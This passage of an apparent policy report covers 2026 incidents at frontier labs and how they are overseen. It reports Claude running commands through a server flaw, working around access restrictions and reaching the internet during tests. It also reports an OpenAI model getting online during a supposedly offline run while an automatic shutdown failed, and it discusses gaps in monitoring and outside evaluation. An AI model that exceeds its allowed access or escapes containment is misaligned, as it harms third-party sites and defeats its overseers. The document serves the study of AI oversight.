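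In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which its first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which was not yet public. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Four cases in 481 million records is a rate of about one in 120 million, but Claude may have had no way to reach the internet in most of those records. In its first search, Anthropic looked only at tests where it believed Claude could have got online, and found three cases in 141,000, or one in 47,000. Anthropic did not give the rate among tests where Claude really was online, which would be the most useful figure.

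The search also shows that people can do little of this work themselves. A person reading one flagged record every five minutes would need about 400 working years to read all 9.2 million. Anthropic had to rely on Claude to check Claude, which works only if the reviewing model reports its findings honestly.

On 9 October Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered ordinary internal use as well as tests. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions, including some on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier four and said they had "minimal real-world impact". It notified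 the agencies and briefed the White House.

Anthropic did not name the organisations and gave few details, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but it means the public has to accept the company's judgement of how much harm its model did. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites but makes the tests less like the work customers and staff will give the model.

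### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet during a training run that should have been offline. OpenAI had relied on a written safety argument. According to the company's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the argument was flawed because it assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect it if it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that an automatic shutdown also failed.

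OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved function calls. The pause therefore covered the company's own agents as well as its experiments. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, work resumed in offline environments on 1 October, after 11 days.

During the pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration, since a new model can behave in ways nobody has seen before.

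OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out rules for three stages:

- **Research.** Training runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has got online, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds.
- **Internal deployment.** OpenAI tests whether the model is aligned before staff use it, then monitors its behaviour closely.
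- **External deployment.** OpenAI adds protection against misuse by customers and against misbehaviour on a large scale.

A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. In 2020 OpenAI reviewed what its customers planned to do with GPT-3. It now requires approval for its own employees' use too, which is an improvement on assuming a model is safe until someone outside the company gets it.

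The 35-second limit matters less than it seems to, because it starts only when someone gives the order. If a problem takes an hour to notice, the model has an hour and 35 seconds to act. In September OpenAI had trouble with its restrictions, monitoring and automatic shutdown, so most of the benefit of the new rules depends on whether those now work.

OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals, which is some evidence that a lab can pause alone. But the pause lasted 11 days, a small part of OpenAI's lead, and the company had a particular fault to repair. The employees who want to stop training are asking for a much larger sacrifice, a pause with no known repair at the end of it.

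### Will labs keep their best models to themselves?

The debate about internal-only models started well before the accidents. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government, or that labs would do something in between.

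The researchers gave these reasons:

| Reason | Favours | Interviews that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Release would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Computing is scarce and worth more inside the lab | Internal use | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Labs need revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Release | 7 |
| Some companies depend on sales or value openness | Release | 6 |
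| Customers know uses that the lab doesn't | Release | 4 |
| Secrets would leak anyway | Release | 3 |

A start-up founder thought people overestimated the chance that labs would keep models secret, because labs have to raise perhaps $20 billion a year and investors want to see growing sales. A researcher at a leading lab argued that AI companies know so little about other fields that they would gain more by trading with them than by trying to automate everything themselves. The researcher also thought the FBI would raid a lab that kept such a powerful model to itself. A doctoral student expected labs to keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained on the large models' outputs.

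So far both camps have been partly right. By late 2026 the public could pay to use very capable models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the labs kept stronger ones for their own use.

The split of ten to four is only a rough guide to what researchers believe. Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and most of them did not take part. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The reasons participants gave are more informative. The two most common arguments for secrecy are about competitors and scarce computing power, and a lab would have both motives even if its model were perfectly safe. As with OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights private, outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether the company is being careful or protecting its business.

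### A growing gap between insiders and everyone else

When a lab releases a model, thousands of people look for its faults. Academics test it, customers complain and rivals publish comparisons. A model used only inside the company gets far less scrutiny, and the lab may also write less about it. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but its risk reports appear only every three to six months. In principle, its staff could use an unreleased model for months before the public heard of it. One non-profit employee in the interview study called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

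The gap between what a lab has and what the public sees grows if the internal models speed up research. Suppose a lab keeps each model to itself for six months. If the model doubles the speed of research, the public is a year of ordinary progress behind, instead of six months. In 17 of the 25 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Researchers brought up the concentration of power in six interviews, and one former lab researcher thought that whoever automated AI research first might gain permanent control over its future.

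The public can benefit from a model it never uses. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and anyone can now read the proof. Mills describes a proposal to do more of this, in which companies would sell products for science, mathematics and business without giving customers the full model. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) compares the idea to the companies' early, limited releases of their most capable models.

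Keeping the model inside the company would prevent a good deal of misuse, since customers who can only ask for help with a proof have few ways to ask for help with a cyberattack. But the company would decide whose problems the model works on. The model would also still carry out long tasks on the company's computers, and its misbehaviour there is the main concern.

### Evaluators inside the company

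If the public can't examine a model, a few outsiders could do it on the public's behalf. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about fixed limits on AI research, but almost all favoured more transparency. Anthropic has made the most ambitious attempt at outside review so far by embedding six evaluators from METR. They work in the company's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

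Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants outside experts to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. These experts should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

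METR's formal rights are fairly strong. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. The company can, however, require METR to remove confidential information. The first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

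METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

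Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate safety reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the race between developers worse. But a company would also want to hide that information from its competitors. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could test METR's interpretation without publishing any of it.

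Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

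Gyges is right that METR can report a dangerous-looking training run but has no authority to stop it. His conclusion still goes too far, because outside scrutiny has already helped uncover a break-in that Anthropic's own search missed. Anthropic discovered this break-in, the fourth, while assembling records to share with METR, so the need to show them to someone else was enough to improve the company's knowledge of its own models.

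Irene Solaiman, who proposed the gradient of release options and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Repeating a test is difficult when the model stays inside the company and only six outsiders can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised more than this. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards on 30 November. Neither gives evaluators a legal right to stay and a regulator who can act on their report, as bank supervisors have.
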